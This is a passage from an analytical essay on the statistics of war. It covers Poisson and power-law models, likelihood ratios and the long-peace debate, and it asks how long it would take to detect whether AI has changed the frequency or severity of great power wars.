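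Even a lull with strong statistical significance can end. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, observed that the world had gone 17 years without an interstate war, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. At the Correlates of War average of one interstate war every 1.91 years, the chance of a gap that long is about 1 in 7,000. Reiter picked the window after seeing that it was quiet, which makes the gap less remarkable than that figure implies, but something may well have changed. Russia then launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

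The assumption that wars occur independently could also be wrong. Coulson (2022), in *On (the Likelihood of) War*, tested it on 3,708 violent conflicts between 1400 and 2000 and rejected the Poisson model, mainly because a few years had far too many outbreaks. This matters less here because the catalogue includes civil wars, and Clauset found that the model fits interstate wars tolerably well. But Coulson also examined the eight conflicts with more than a million casualties. The gaps between them averaged 43.6 years with a standard deviation of 75.1, whereas in a Poisson process the two would be about equal. (Coulson calls 75.1 a variance, but the paper's later arithmetic works only if it is a standard deviation.)

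When gaps vary this much, long quiet spells and sudden bursts are both more common, so they are weaker evidence that the underlying rate has changed. If great power wars were as clustered as Coulson's eight conflicts, detecting a small change would take roughly three times as long. Seven gaps are far too few to establish that they are, and one of the eight conflicts was the Nigerian civil war, which was not a war between great powers. The tripled figures are therefore unreliable, but the original estimates are more likely to be too short than too long.

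### Detecting a large rise means having the wars

Only the tenfold rise could be detected within an analyst's normal career. It would bring the annual risk of systemic war to 20 percent, and the analyst would detect it by observing at least two such wars in 15 years.

One war would usually not be enough to detect a change. At the 2 percent baseline, a single systemic war is statistically significant only if it begins within about two and a half years of the start of the count. Even after a tenfold rise in frequency, the chance of a war that early is only 40 percent. After a fivefold rise, the first war would come after ten years on average and the fourth after forty, and it would typically take that fourth war to detect the rise.

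A better analysis of the same counts would not solve this problem. In a Poisson process, the intervals between wars are the only information about the rate, and a very short interval can be observed only after a second war has begun, or a first war if the count starts from a fixed date. It is also doubtful that anyone would be compiling the dataset after a systemic war in the nuclear age.

Analysts would test the data every year rather than once after 15 years, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent would require a stricter threshold for each test, so detecting a change would take more wars or more years of data.

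### Weighing the evidence year by year

A yes-or-no significance test gives the same result for 20 years of peace as for 149, since neither is statistically significant. A better approach is to compare two hypotheses directly, which uses every year as evidence. The comparison relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. By Bayes' rule, an analyst multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

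Suppose AI has either doubled the annual rate of systemic war from 2 to 4 percent or left it unchanged. The probability of 20 years without a systemic war is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent, at the doubled rate and e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, at the old one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. The probability of a war in any given year is 3.9 percent at the doubled rate and just under 2 percent at the old one, so the likelihood ratio for a war is about 2.

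Someone who initially saw a 25 percent chance that AI had doubled the rate of systemic war should lower that to 18 percent after 20 years of peace. If a systemic war broke out in the first year instead, they should raise it to 40 percent. Both changes are meaningful, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether AI had doubled the rate.

The likelihood ratio for a new rate of r times the old rate, compared with the old rate, is r^k × e^(−(r−1)m), where k is the number of wars observed and m is the average number the old rate would have produced over the same period. At the baseline of 2 percent a year, m is 0.4 over 20 years.

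| Hypothesis, compared with no change | No war in 20 years | One war | Two wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate halved | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rate doubled | 0.67 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Rate up fivefold | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Rate up tenfold | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The most useful result, in the first column, is that twenty years of peace would be strong evidence against a tenfold rise in the frequency of great power war and fairly strong evidence against a fivefold one. It would do much less to distinguish a doubling from no change, and almost nothing to show whether AI has made such a war less likely.

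The middle column shows that one systemic war in 20 years, however alarming, barely changes the odds of a fivefold rise. Two wars would be expected at the fivefold rate, and seeing only one is about as likely at that rate as at the original rate. A tenfold rise would be expected to produce four, so a single war is evidence against it.

Statistical significance can also overstate the evidence. Two systemic wars in 15 years would pass the 5 percent test, since the chance of at least two at the old rate is only 3.7 percent. But exactly two wars would be only 6.7 times as likely if the rate had risen tenfold as if it had not changed. Someone who had given a tenfold rise a 1 percent chance should then give it about 6 percent.

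The 81 years since 1945 fall well short of 150, yet the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) attributes the absence of a world war to "random luck". That claim is too strong if the absence of wars is the only evidence. The chance of 81 years without a systemic war is 20 percent at the old rate and 44 percent at half that rate. The peace is therefore about 2.2 times as probable if the risk has halved, which is modest evidence of a decline. Braumoeller's case does not rest only on the absence of a world war. He told 80,000 Hours that patterns in the outbreak of wars are hard to detect and that he puts more faith in lesser disputes, which are more numerous.

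The Bayesian version is better than the test because it doesn't turn weak evidence into "no effect", it distinguishes large changes from small ones, and the analyst can combine it with evidence from faster indicators. But it can't get more information out of the data than they contain. If AI had doubled the rate, the likelihood ratio in favor of a doubling would grow by about 0.8 percent a year on average, and would take about 300 years to reach ten to one. For a fivefold rise it would take about 28 years, with nearly three systemic wars expected in that time.

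The result also depends on the analyst's prior probability of a doubling. After 20 peaceful years, an analyst who started at 5 percent would be at 3.4 percent and one who started at 50 percent would be at 40 percent, so they would still disagree nearly as much as before.

### Should anyone wait for significance?

Nobody should wait for a result at the 5 percent level before acting, because that threshold is only a convention for deciding what counts as a finding. It doesn't account for how bad a war would be or how easy a precaution would be to take. Braumoeller compares complacency about war to cancelling earthquake insurance because there haven't been any earthquakes recently. Homeowners don't need proof that earthquakes have become more frequent before they insure a house.

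It seems reasonable for governments to act on a possible increase in risk before statistics can confirm it. Over 20 years, a doubling of the risk would raise the chance of at least one systemic war from 33 to 55 percent. For someone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI has doubled the risk, that possibility adds about 5.5 percentage points to the expected risk. If the war were as deadly as the Second World War, this would mean over 900,000 additional expected battle deaths, not counting civilians. That could justify a great deal of government spending on crisis hotlines or limits on military AI, and it would be foolish to postpone the spending for the 450 years it would take to detect the change.

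But the 25 percent came from arguments about bargaining, decision times and first strikes, or from other kinds of evidence, rather than from counting wars. A person who found those arguments unconvincing could replace it with 2 percent. The objection justifies acting on one's beliefs, but it doesn't show which beliefs are right. Someone who thinks AI makes war less likely and wants governments to adopt it faster could use the same objection.

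A looser threshold does not help much either, because most of the difficulty comes from how rarely these wars happen. If an analyst accepted a 20 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent, but still wanted 80 percent power, detecting a doubling from the 2 percent baseline would take about 230 years instead of 450, and at least seven systemic wars instead of 15.

The same limit applies to detecting whether government action has reduced the risk. If AI had doubled the annual risk of great power war to 4 percent and a treaty then brought it back down to 2 percent, it would take about 490 years to show from the war record that the treaty had worked.

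## Why a change in the severity of wars is even harder to see

AI could make the world much more dangerous without changing the number of wars, if the wars that did begin grew larger. Researchers call the size of a war its severity and usually measure it in battle deaths. A test for a change in severity can use all 95 interstate wars on the Correlates of War (COW) list, while a test for a change in frequency can use only the ten or so systemic wars. But war sizes vary so much that even 95 wars provide little information about the largest ones.

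### Richardson's power law

Lewis Fry Richardson, who modeled the timing of wars as a Poisson process, also found that the sizes of wars in his data for 1820 to 1945 roughly followed a power law, in which the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly large wars become rare, so a lower α means more very large wars.

The pattern usually holds only above some minimum size, x_min. Above it, the chance that a war reaches size x is (x ÷ x_min)^(−(α − 1)).

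Clauset fitted this curve to the COW wars. He found that it fits the 51 of the 95 wars that reached 7,061 battle deaths, and he estimated α at 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The power in the formula is then −0.53, so a war that reaches any given size in this tail has about a 30 percent chance of reaching ten times that size.

| Battle deaths, at least | Share of wars in the tail | Expected number out of 51 |
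|---|---|---|
| 7,061 | 100% | 51 |
| 70,610 | 30% | 15 |
| 706,100 | 8.7% | 4.4 |
| 7.06 million | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 16.6 million (the Second World War) | 1.6% | 0.8 |

The power law fits well, with a p-value of 0.78, compared with 0.13 for the Poisson model of when wars begin. But Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that analysts can rarely do more than show that their data are consistent with a power law. The doubt is greatest for the bottom two rows of the table, which matter most for catastrophic risk, because the evidence there consists of little more than the two World Wars.

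### An average that never settles

Comparing average death tolls before and after some date doesn't work as a test of whether wars are getting worse, because the power law for war deaths has an exponent (α) of 1.53. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law has no finite mean when α is 2 or less.

We can see why by sorting wars into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below. At α = 1.53, each band holds about 30 percent as many wars as the one below it, but those wars are ten times as deadly, so each band adds about three times as many deaths as the one below and the total grows without limit as bands are added. If α were 2.5, each band would hold only 3 percent as many wars and add about a third as many deaths, so the total would approach a finite limit.

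Any real list of wars has a finite average, but that average depends heavily on whether the list includes a giant war. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 93,334 battle deaths for the 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the COW data. One more war the size of the Second World War would raise that average to about 517,000. The average would jump fivefold after decades of apparent calm, even though α had stayed the same.

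Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the largest war in a longer list is likely to be larger. By Newman's formula, the typical size of the largest of n wars grows as n^(1/(α−1)). Doubling the number of wars makes the largest about 3.7 times as big and nearly doubles the average war size.

Estimates of the exponent α are much steadier than estimates of the average. The standard formula, α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(x_i ÷ x_min), uses the logarithm of each war's size, so a war a thousand times larger than another doesn't count a thousand times as much. Removing the Second World War from Clauset's 51 wars would move α only from 1.53 to about 1.57. An analyst looking for an effect of AI on severity should therefore test for a change in α rather than in the average.

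### A ceiling on the size of wars

Taken literally, Clauset's curve implies that about one in every 1,500 wars in the tail would kill more than 7.2 billion people, the population of the world in 2015. The infinite mean depends on these impossible wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a way to rule out such wars while keeping the heavy tail.

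They collected 565 conflicts from AD 60 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Their list is much broader than COW's because it includes civil wars, civilian deaths and mass killing by dictatorships. They then set the upper limit on deaths, H, at the world's population and rescaled the death counts so that this limit became infinite. If L is the smallest size they study, a conflict with Y deaths gets the new value L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)).

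This stretching barely changes the death toll of any war on record. The Second World War's toll, counting deaths of all kinds, rises from about 73 million to about 73.4 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and the toll of one that killed everybody would become infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched values, using standard methods for unbounded data, and then converted the result back to real deaths. The converted curve has a finite mean, which they call the "shadow mean".

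The fitted tail has an α of roughly 1.6 to 1.7, close to Clauset's figure. With past deaths scaled to today's population, the shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths is 36.9 million, while the recorded average is 17.7 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. Scaling greatly increases the death tolls of ancient conflicts. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, goes from perhaps 13 million deaths to about 390 million. Without scaling, the shadow mean is still at least 1.6 times the recorded average.

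The average severity of recorded wars understates the true average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that even a list covering two thousand years will probably not include one. If a huge war broke out in the 2030s, anyone studying AI's effect by comparing that war with the historical average would overestimate how much the world had changed.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. No conflict in the dataset killed more than about 19 percent of the people then alive, but under the fitted parameters, conflicts deadlier than that account for more than half of the shadow mean. Nobody has observed whether the fitted curve holds for conflicts that large. The exponent changed little when Cirillo and Taleb resampled their conflicts 100,000 times, and when they varied uncertain death tolls between the lowest and highest estimates. But Spagat and van Weezel object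 in *On the Decline of War* (2018) that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers examine the dataset.

A ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean is still hard to estimate, as Cirillo himself concedes in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods.

### How large a shift would show

An analyst could fit one exponent to the old COW wars and another to the wars that begin in the next 30 years, then compare them. The standard error of an estimated exponent α is (α − 1) ÷ √n, where n is the number of wars in the tail. For the old record, that is 0.53 ÷ √51, or 0.074.

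At the past rate of one interstate war every 1.91 years, 30 years would bring about 16 new wars, of which eight or nine would pass 7,061 battle deaths. The standard error of the new exponent would be about 0.18. The error of the difference is the square root of 0.074² + 0.18², or roughly 0.2. For 80 percent power in a test at the 5 percent level, the true difference has to be 2.8 times that error: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck hides the change only one time in five. The exponent would have to shift by about 0.55. (This test is two-sided, since AI might make wars either larger or smaller.)

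| Years of new wars | New wars in the tail | Smallest shift in α detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 180 | 51 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 141 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.21 |

The bottom row shows that even if the analyst knew the new exponent exactly, the old one would still be uncertain by 0.074, because waiting adds no data from the nineteenth century. A shift in the exponent smaller than about 0.2 would probably never be detectable.

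The formula is rough when there are only eight new wars. It implies that α would have to fall by 0.55, to 0.98, before the change was detectable, which is impossible because a power law without an upper limit needs an exponent above 1. A more careful calculation, which lets the error change with the exponent, shows that α would have to fall to about 1.2 or rise to about 2.6. At 1.2, more than a fifth of the wars in the tail would be at least as large as the Second World War, so the 30 years would contain about two of them. As with frequency, a rise in severity would mostly be detectable only after wars that large had occurred.

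Much smaller shifts would matter a great deal. If α fell from 1.53 to 1.43, the chance that a war in the tail reached the size of the Second World War would more than double, from 1.6 to 3.5 percent. If wars started as often as before, the chance of at least one war that size within a century would rise from 37 to 63 percent. (Clauset estimates 43 percent without any shift, probably because he averages over many fitted curves, and those with low exponents imply far more giant wars.) The test would have about an 8 percent chance of detecting this shift after 30 years, barely better than its false-alarm rate, and about a 30 percent chance with unlimited new data.

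Spagat and van Weezel estimate the exponent at 1.54 before 1945 and 1.55 after, but this match is only limited evidence that nothing changed. If the tail divides in the same proportion as the full list, the later exponent is estimated from about 20 wars, and the true difference would have to be roughly 0.44 for the comparison to have 80 percent power. Researchers debating the long peace therefore also use simulations and searches for change-points.

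A change confined to the largest wars would be even harder to see. Spagat and van Weezel imagine that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. No later war has come near that size, which is consistent with the idea but only weak evidence for it. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing no such war among the 38 on the COW list since 1946 would still be about 53 percent, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a change is only about 1.9.

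The risk of a very large war can also persist through a long run of smaller ones. In a list that includes civil wars, 2 of the 362 wars from 1816 to 1945, or about 0.6 percent, reached the size of the First World War. Spagat and van Weezel point out that at this rate the world would have nearly a one-in-three chance of getting through 200 more wars without another that large.

These calculations use wars of every kind, most of which did not have a great power on each side. An exponent estimated from only the ten or so great power wars since 1816 would have a standard error of about 0.17, even if the curve fitted them. The larger sample helps only if AI affects great power wars and ordinary interstate wars in the same way. That is questionable because several of the routes to war discussed earlier, such as threats to a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, apply only to the strongest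 states.

### How wars become large

A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. If AI changes the severity of wars, it may do so by changing how they escalate, and a single war can provide several years of evidence about escalation.

Clauset and colleagues studied this with yearly battle deaths from the Peace Research Institute Oslo for 1946 to 2008. The data covered 299 civil wars but only 22 conflicts in the interstate group. For each pair of consecutive years in a war, they calculated an escalation factor by dividing the second year's deaths by the first year's, so a factor of 3 means deaths tripled.

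These factors multiply, so small early differences become very large. A war that kills 10,000 people in its first year will kill 130,000 over three years if annual deaths triple each year, but about 14,400 if they fall to a third each year.

In 44 percent of the year-to-year comparisons for civil wars, the recorded level of fighting did not change, partly because the compilers often knew only a war's total deaths and spread them evenly over the years. When it did change, escalation and de-escalation were about equally likely, even for changes of tenfold or more. In each additional year of war, the risk that deaths would roughly double was about 10 percent, and the risk that they would grow tenfold or more was about 1 percent.

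This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fighting resolves disagreements about who is stronger. If the two sides learned more about their chances from each battle, wars should tend to de-escalate as they go on. The study's tentative explanation is that commitment problems play a larger part once a war has begun. If so, AI that improved both sides' information before a war might do less to limit the war's size.

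Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate, but intense interstate wars did not. A rebel army may run out of recruits and money, while a state can conscript, raise taxes and bring in allies. Simulated civil wars built from the recorded starting sizes, durations and escalation factors closely matched the real distribution of sizes. Without escalation, the simulations produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

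The researchers had only 97 yearly changes from 18 interstate wars, too few to build a separate model. They borrowed the escalation factors from civil wars, removed the tendency of large wars to de-escalate, and multiplied the starting sizes by 20. The simulated wars then resembled the 95 on the COW list, especially when escalation was faster. But several different versions fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't show which one is right. It is still plausible that large interstate wars come mostly from escalation, because the version without escalation produced none that were large enough.

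The same process makes the final size of a war very hard to forecast. For hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the simulated outcomes ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 battle deaths. Interstate wars don't tend to de-escalate, so their range should be at least as wide. A single war that grew far larger than expected after armies adopted AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made it grow.

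Escalation factors might still reveal a change sooner than final sizes would. The interstate data contain about 1.5 yearly changes per calendar year, or about 46 in 30 years. Suppose AI raised the chance that a war's deaths at least double from one year to the next, from 10 percent to 20 percent. A one-sided test on 46 changes would then have about 59 percent power, compared with 8 percent for the test on final sizes. However, the two tests measure different things, and consecutive years of the same war are not fully independent. The escalation test would also require someone to keep collecting yearly deaths by the same method, and nearly all the evidence would come from wars between smaller powers.

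### Do battle deaths still measure severity?

A battle death doesn't represent the same amount of fighting in 1870, 2000 and 2040, though every test so far assumes that it does. One reason is that military medicine has improved, as Fazal describes in *Dead Wrong?* (2014). For most of history, about three soldiers were wounded for each one killed. The Belfer Center's *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, a summary of her research, puts the recent American ratio at between 10 and 17 to one.

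A war with 1,000 battle deaths has 4,000 casualties if three people are wounded for each one killed, and 11,000 if ten are. In *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, Fazal attributes the rise in this ratio to healthier recruits, better battlefield medicine, faster evacuation and body armor. She accepts that poorer countries, where most wars now take place, have gained much less from these improvements. But her estimates suggest that counting the wounded would shrink the apparent decline in armed conflict since 1946 from 50 percent to under 20 percent.

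If medicine reduced deaths by the same proportion in every war, the power law's exponent would stay the same, because a power law keeps its shape when every value is multiplied by the same number. But fewer wars would pass any fixed threshold. If every army went from three wounded per death to ten, the number of wars above 7,061 deaths would fall by about 40 percent, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a fall in the frequency of war.

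The war in Ukraine suggests that the trend can reverse. In *Conflict, CASEVAC, and the Golden Hour in the Age of Persistent Surveillance* (2026), Kai Gilmour Gath, a former soldier who fought there, describes how drones watch for stretcher parties and attack them, often within three to five minutes. Wounded soldiers may wait days for evacuation. McCabe's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) estimates about 1.4 million Russian casualties, including 450,000 deaths, which is roughly two wounded or missing for each death. Breaking Defense (2025), citing purported leaked Russian documents, reports only 1.3 wounded per death in some sectors. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, commanders say that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties now die, but the outlet is Ukrainian and has an interest in reporting high Russian losses.

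Even on McCabe's more cautious numbers, fighting that causes 11,000 casualties would kill about 3,500 soldiers, compared with 1,000 if ten were wounded for each one killed. A measure of human loss should include the extra deaths, but they don't mean that the war involved more states, troops or battles. If AI-guided drones spread the same conditions to other wars, recorded severity would rise even if governments were no more willing to escalate.

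Uncrewed weapons could also lower the number of battle deaths by taking soldiers' places. One Ukrainian operator told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two ground robots in its last 60 missions, and counts of battle deaths don't include robots. So far, though, many soldiers are still on the battlefield, and drones are clearly hitting a great many of them. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that Ukraine's Defense Ministry credits its drones with killing or wounding that many Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. The figure comes from one of the combatants and may be too high.

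If machines replace soldiers mainly in the largest wars, where the richest states fight, the exponent α itself will change. Suppose machines halved battle deaths in a war the size of the Second World War, made no difference in a war of 7,061 deaths, and between those sizes had an effect that grew in proportion to the logarithm of the war's size. The measured α would rise from 1.53 to about 1.58. That rise would offset half of the fall from 1.53 to 1.43 that more than doubles the danger.

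*Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) finds that ordinary recording errors can also bias the estimated exponent, and suggests grouping sizes into broad logarithmic bins to reduce the bias. Binning helps with rough counts, but it can't correct for a steady change in what the counts mean.

The choice of unit can change which war counts as the most severe. The war between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s was the most severe between 1816 and 1980 when battle deaths are measured relative to the populations of the countries fighting. Newman gives it 382 battle deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 106 for the Second World War.

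Civilians are the largest group that battle-death counts leave out. COW lists 910,084 battle deaths for the Korean War, while Spagat and van Weezel note that a full count including famine could reach 5 or 6 million. In a nuclear war between great powers, most of the dead would probably be civilians, so battle deaths would reflect only a small part of any effect AI had on the war's severity.

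## The dispute over the long peace since 1945

Researchers have already tried to detect whether the risk of war changed after the Second World War. The standard lists of wars cover about sixty years after the suspected change, which is more data than anyone will have about AI for decades. Researchers have published at least half a dozen studies on the question and still disagree about whether the risk changed.

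The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace" in 1986. He was struck that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone four decades without fighting each other, despite huge arsenals and many provocations that might once have led to war. As Spagat and colleagues point out, he did not mean that wars had stopped.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the idea famous in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argued that nearly every kind of violence he could measure had declined, and credited much of this to democracy, trade and information. His narrower case about war rested on the long peace and on a "new peace" after the Cold War. He accepted that war sizes have a heavy tail, and thought a war that killed 100 million people was extremely unlikely but not astronomically so.

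Critics replied that when war sizes have a heavy tail, a long peace can occur by chance even if the risk of war has not fallen. *Forecasting* gives the bluntest version of this argument, that large wars are so far apart that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless. It quotes the Victorian writer Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought that wars were becoming less frequent, although the Crimean War had just ended a peace of nearly forty years that he considered unparalleled in history.

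### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset asked whether the long peace could have occurred without any underlying change. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the 95 wars on the COW list. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset's stationary model keeps the year in which each war began but discards its size. It then gives every war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real ones, and the same size can come up more than once. A war that began in 1850 is as likely as one that began in 1939 to get the death toll of the Second World War. Clauset generated many histories this way, and 62.2 percent of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Two other versions of the model, which allow more variation,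 led to the same conclusion.

Ten of the 19 earlier large wars began between 1914 and 1939, a period he calls the "great violence". A cluster that dense appeared in about 11 percent of the simulated histories, so it isn't rare enough to rule out a constant process.

Clauset then ran the model forward from 2003, with new wars beginning at the historical rate and sizes drawn from the same list. He compared these simulated futures with a continuation of the postwar pace of one large war every 12.8 years. The postwar pace would have to continue for about 100 years before 95 percent of the simulated futures had more large wars, which would make the long peace statistically significant. If there had been no large war anywhere after 2003, this would have taken only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that possibility.

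Clauset says that a change may have occurred since 1945 but cannot have been dramatic, and he cites good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy reduce the chance of war. He also suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more violent, so that the world total hardly changed.

### A lull somewhere, or a lull after 1945?

The 62 percent is the chance of finding such a lull somewhere in 181 years of history. The chance that the years after the Second World War in particular would be so quiet is much smaller.

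The same counts give an estimate of that second chance. If a quarter of all wars are large, the 38 on the COW list since 1946 should include nine or ten large ones, and the chance of five or fewer is about 6 percent. The table adds two other reasonable versions of the question. The first figure is Clauset's, and the rest are simple calculations from his counts.

| Question about the same wars | Chance if nothing changed |
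|---|---|
| Does a lull like this appear anywhere between 1823 and 2003? | 62% |
| Do five or fewer of the 24 large wars begin in the 58 years after 1945? | 17% |
| Are five or fewer of the 38 wars after 1945 large, if a quarter of all wars are? | 6% |
| Are five or fewer of those 38 large, given that 19 of the 57 earlier wars were? | 2% |

The second and fourth rows differ because the list contains more wars per year after 1945 than before. Large wars became somewhat less frequent, but their share of all the wars on the list fell much more. The share could have fallen because wars really were staying small, or because the compilers missed many small wars in the nineteenth century.

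The first row differs from the rest because it doesn't single out 1945. Singling out that year is justified if there was a reason to pick it before looking at the record. *Forecasting* suggests that the long peace may be a case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. This is partly fair, since Gaddis named the long peace only after four decades of it, and it begins just after the deadliest war on the list. But 1945 was the year of the first nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations, and many people expected at the time that one or the other would change how states fought. The right figure is probably well above 2 percent and well below 62 percent.

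### Letting the data choose the date

An analyst who doesn't want to pick a dividing year can use change-point methods, which compare the wars before and after every possible date and find the date where they differ most.

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort did this with Clauset's data in a 2018 post for the University of Oslo. He used only the 51 wars in the power-law tail. The clearest break came on 7 February 1965, when the COW list begins the second phase of the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 for the 37 wars before the break and 1.93 for the 14 after it, which means very large wars had become rarer. The p-value for the difference was 0.007.

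That p-value would be right if someone had proposed 1965 in advance, but nobody had, and the largest of many differences will usually look significant. Hjort's fitted break makes the observed war sizes about ten times as probable as a constant exponent does, but choosing the date and both exponents to fit the data guarantees some improvement. He also ran two general checks that don't assume a date. One was not significant, and the other had a p-value of 0.06.

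Røsjø (2018), in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, reports that Pinker called the analysis "fascinating and sophisticated". Hjort's colleague Céline Cunen cautioned that the 1965 date was not "bomb-proof". Hjort's suggested explanation for the date was that Vietnam was the first televised war and that public opposition made it harder for America and its allies to start another.

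In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modeled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and the most likely change-point moved to 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, though he still saw a clear difference between the deaths before and after.

Both analyses used the same wars, but a different statistical model moved the break by 15 years. Television can't explain a break in 1950, and Spagat and colleagues credit the Korean War instead. North Korea failed to conquer the South, the American-led force failed to conquer the North, and both blocs learned that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very dangerous. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Jervis had already called Korea a turning point, so nobody invented this explanation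 to fit the statistics. But a competent historian could also make a good case for 1945, 1965 or 1989, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence for any one date.

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), Fagan, Knight and colleagues allowed any number of breaks and assumed no particular distribution of war sizes. They tested their method on simulated wars, where they knew the right answer. Such methods add a break only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty, and the team tried two ways of setting that penalty.

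In simulated series of 600 wars with no break, the more cautious procedure correctly found none in only about 55 percent of trials, while the other found three or more breaks in about 64 percent. When there was a real break after 300 wars, with the exponent rising from 2.05 to 2.55, the less cautious procedure did better. Even so, only 32 percent of the breaks it reported were within eight wars of the true one, compared with 17 percent for the cautious procedure. Eight wars is about three years of history, so neither method can reliably distinguish a break in 1945 from one in 1950.

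Fagan and colleagues therefore have most confidence in a break that both procedures find. Requiring agreement should remove many false alarms, but because both procedures measure fit in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. Both procedures became more precise as the researchers increased the number of wars on each side of the break from 30 to 1,000. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 are close to the bottom of that range.

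To get more data, they combined COW's lists of interstate, civil, colonial and non-state wars. Both procedures found breaks in 1913 and 1946 in the combined data, whereas in the Expanded War Dataset they did not agree on any date for the raw death counts. As a check, they analyzed the non-state wars separately and found no breaks, which shows that the method doesn't find breaks in every dataset.

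Breaks in 1913 and 1946 are evidence that the period between them was unusually violent, but not that the world has since become more peaceful than it was in the nineteenth century. Clauset's counts support this reading. They include ten large wars from 1914 to 1939 and nine from 1823 to 1913. The earlier rate, one every ten years, is not very different from the rate since 1940, one every 12.8 years. The long peace may be largely a return to normal after thirty exceptionally violent years.

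### A different list of wars

All of these studies rely on COW or on lists derived from it. Spagat and colleagues used the broader Project Mars list instead and found the opposite trend in how often wars began. In the COW list of interstate wars, wars began about half as often in the nineteenth century as in either later period, but in Project Mars they began almost twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950.

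| Period | Conventional wars per year | Wars with over 100,000 killed in action |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 |

The strongest statistical result in the dispute is the drop in the number of wars after 1950. From 1800 to 1950 there were an average of 1.34 wars a year. At that rate, the next 61 years should have brought about 82 wars, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of 49 or fewer would have been below 0.0001.

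The calculation treats 1.34 as the exact rate before 1950, but that figure is an estimate from 203 wars. Allowing for the uncertainty raises the p-value to a little under 0.001, which is still very strong evidence of a decline. A more important problem is that much of the decline came before 1950. The rate fell by 31 percent from the nineteenth century to the first half of the twentieth, and by another 23 percent after that. When Spagat and colleagues compare the rate after 1950 with the 1900–1950 rate alone, they get a p-value of 0.07. The Mars data are therefore convincing evidence that wars have become less frequent since the nineteenth century, but much less convincing evidence that the rate changed in 1950. They also don't test the 1950 date independently, because the earlier studies that suggested it used many of the same wars.

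The evidence also weakens as the wars get larger. After 1950 there were 28 wars above the median size of 4,178 killed, compared with about 40 expected at the earlier rate, and Spagat and colleagues give a p-value just over 0.03. Treating the earlier rate as an estimate here too raises the p-value to roughly 0.06. Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a decline among the largest quarter of wars. Wars with more than 100,000 killed occurred at a rate of 6.6 per century both before and after 1950.

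A Bayesian version of the analysis gives a 91 percent probability of a decline in wars of all sizes with a prior based on the 1800–1950 average, and 79 percent with one based on the 1900–1950 average. For wars with more than 30,000 killed, the result depends on whether the analysis uses high or low estimates of deaths, and sometimes suggests there was no decline.

The university's record lists the paper by Spagat and colleagues as an unpublished working paper from March 2023. In 2025 Clauset and colleagues still described claims of lasting trends toward fewer or smaller wars as controversial. By the calculation in the Mars paper, four more wars in the top quarter by size between 2012 and 2031 would make the apparent slowdown in wars of that size statistically insignificant. The war in Ukraine is one, and the war of 2020–22 in Ethiopia's Tigray region is probably another.

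### Deaths, or deaths per head?

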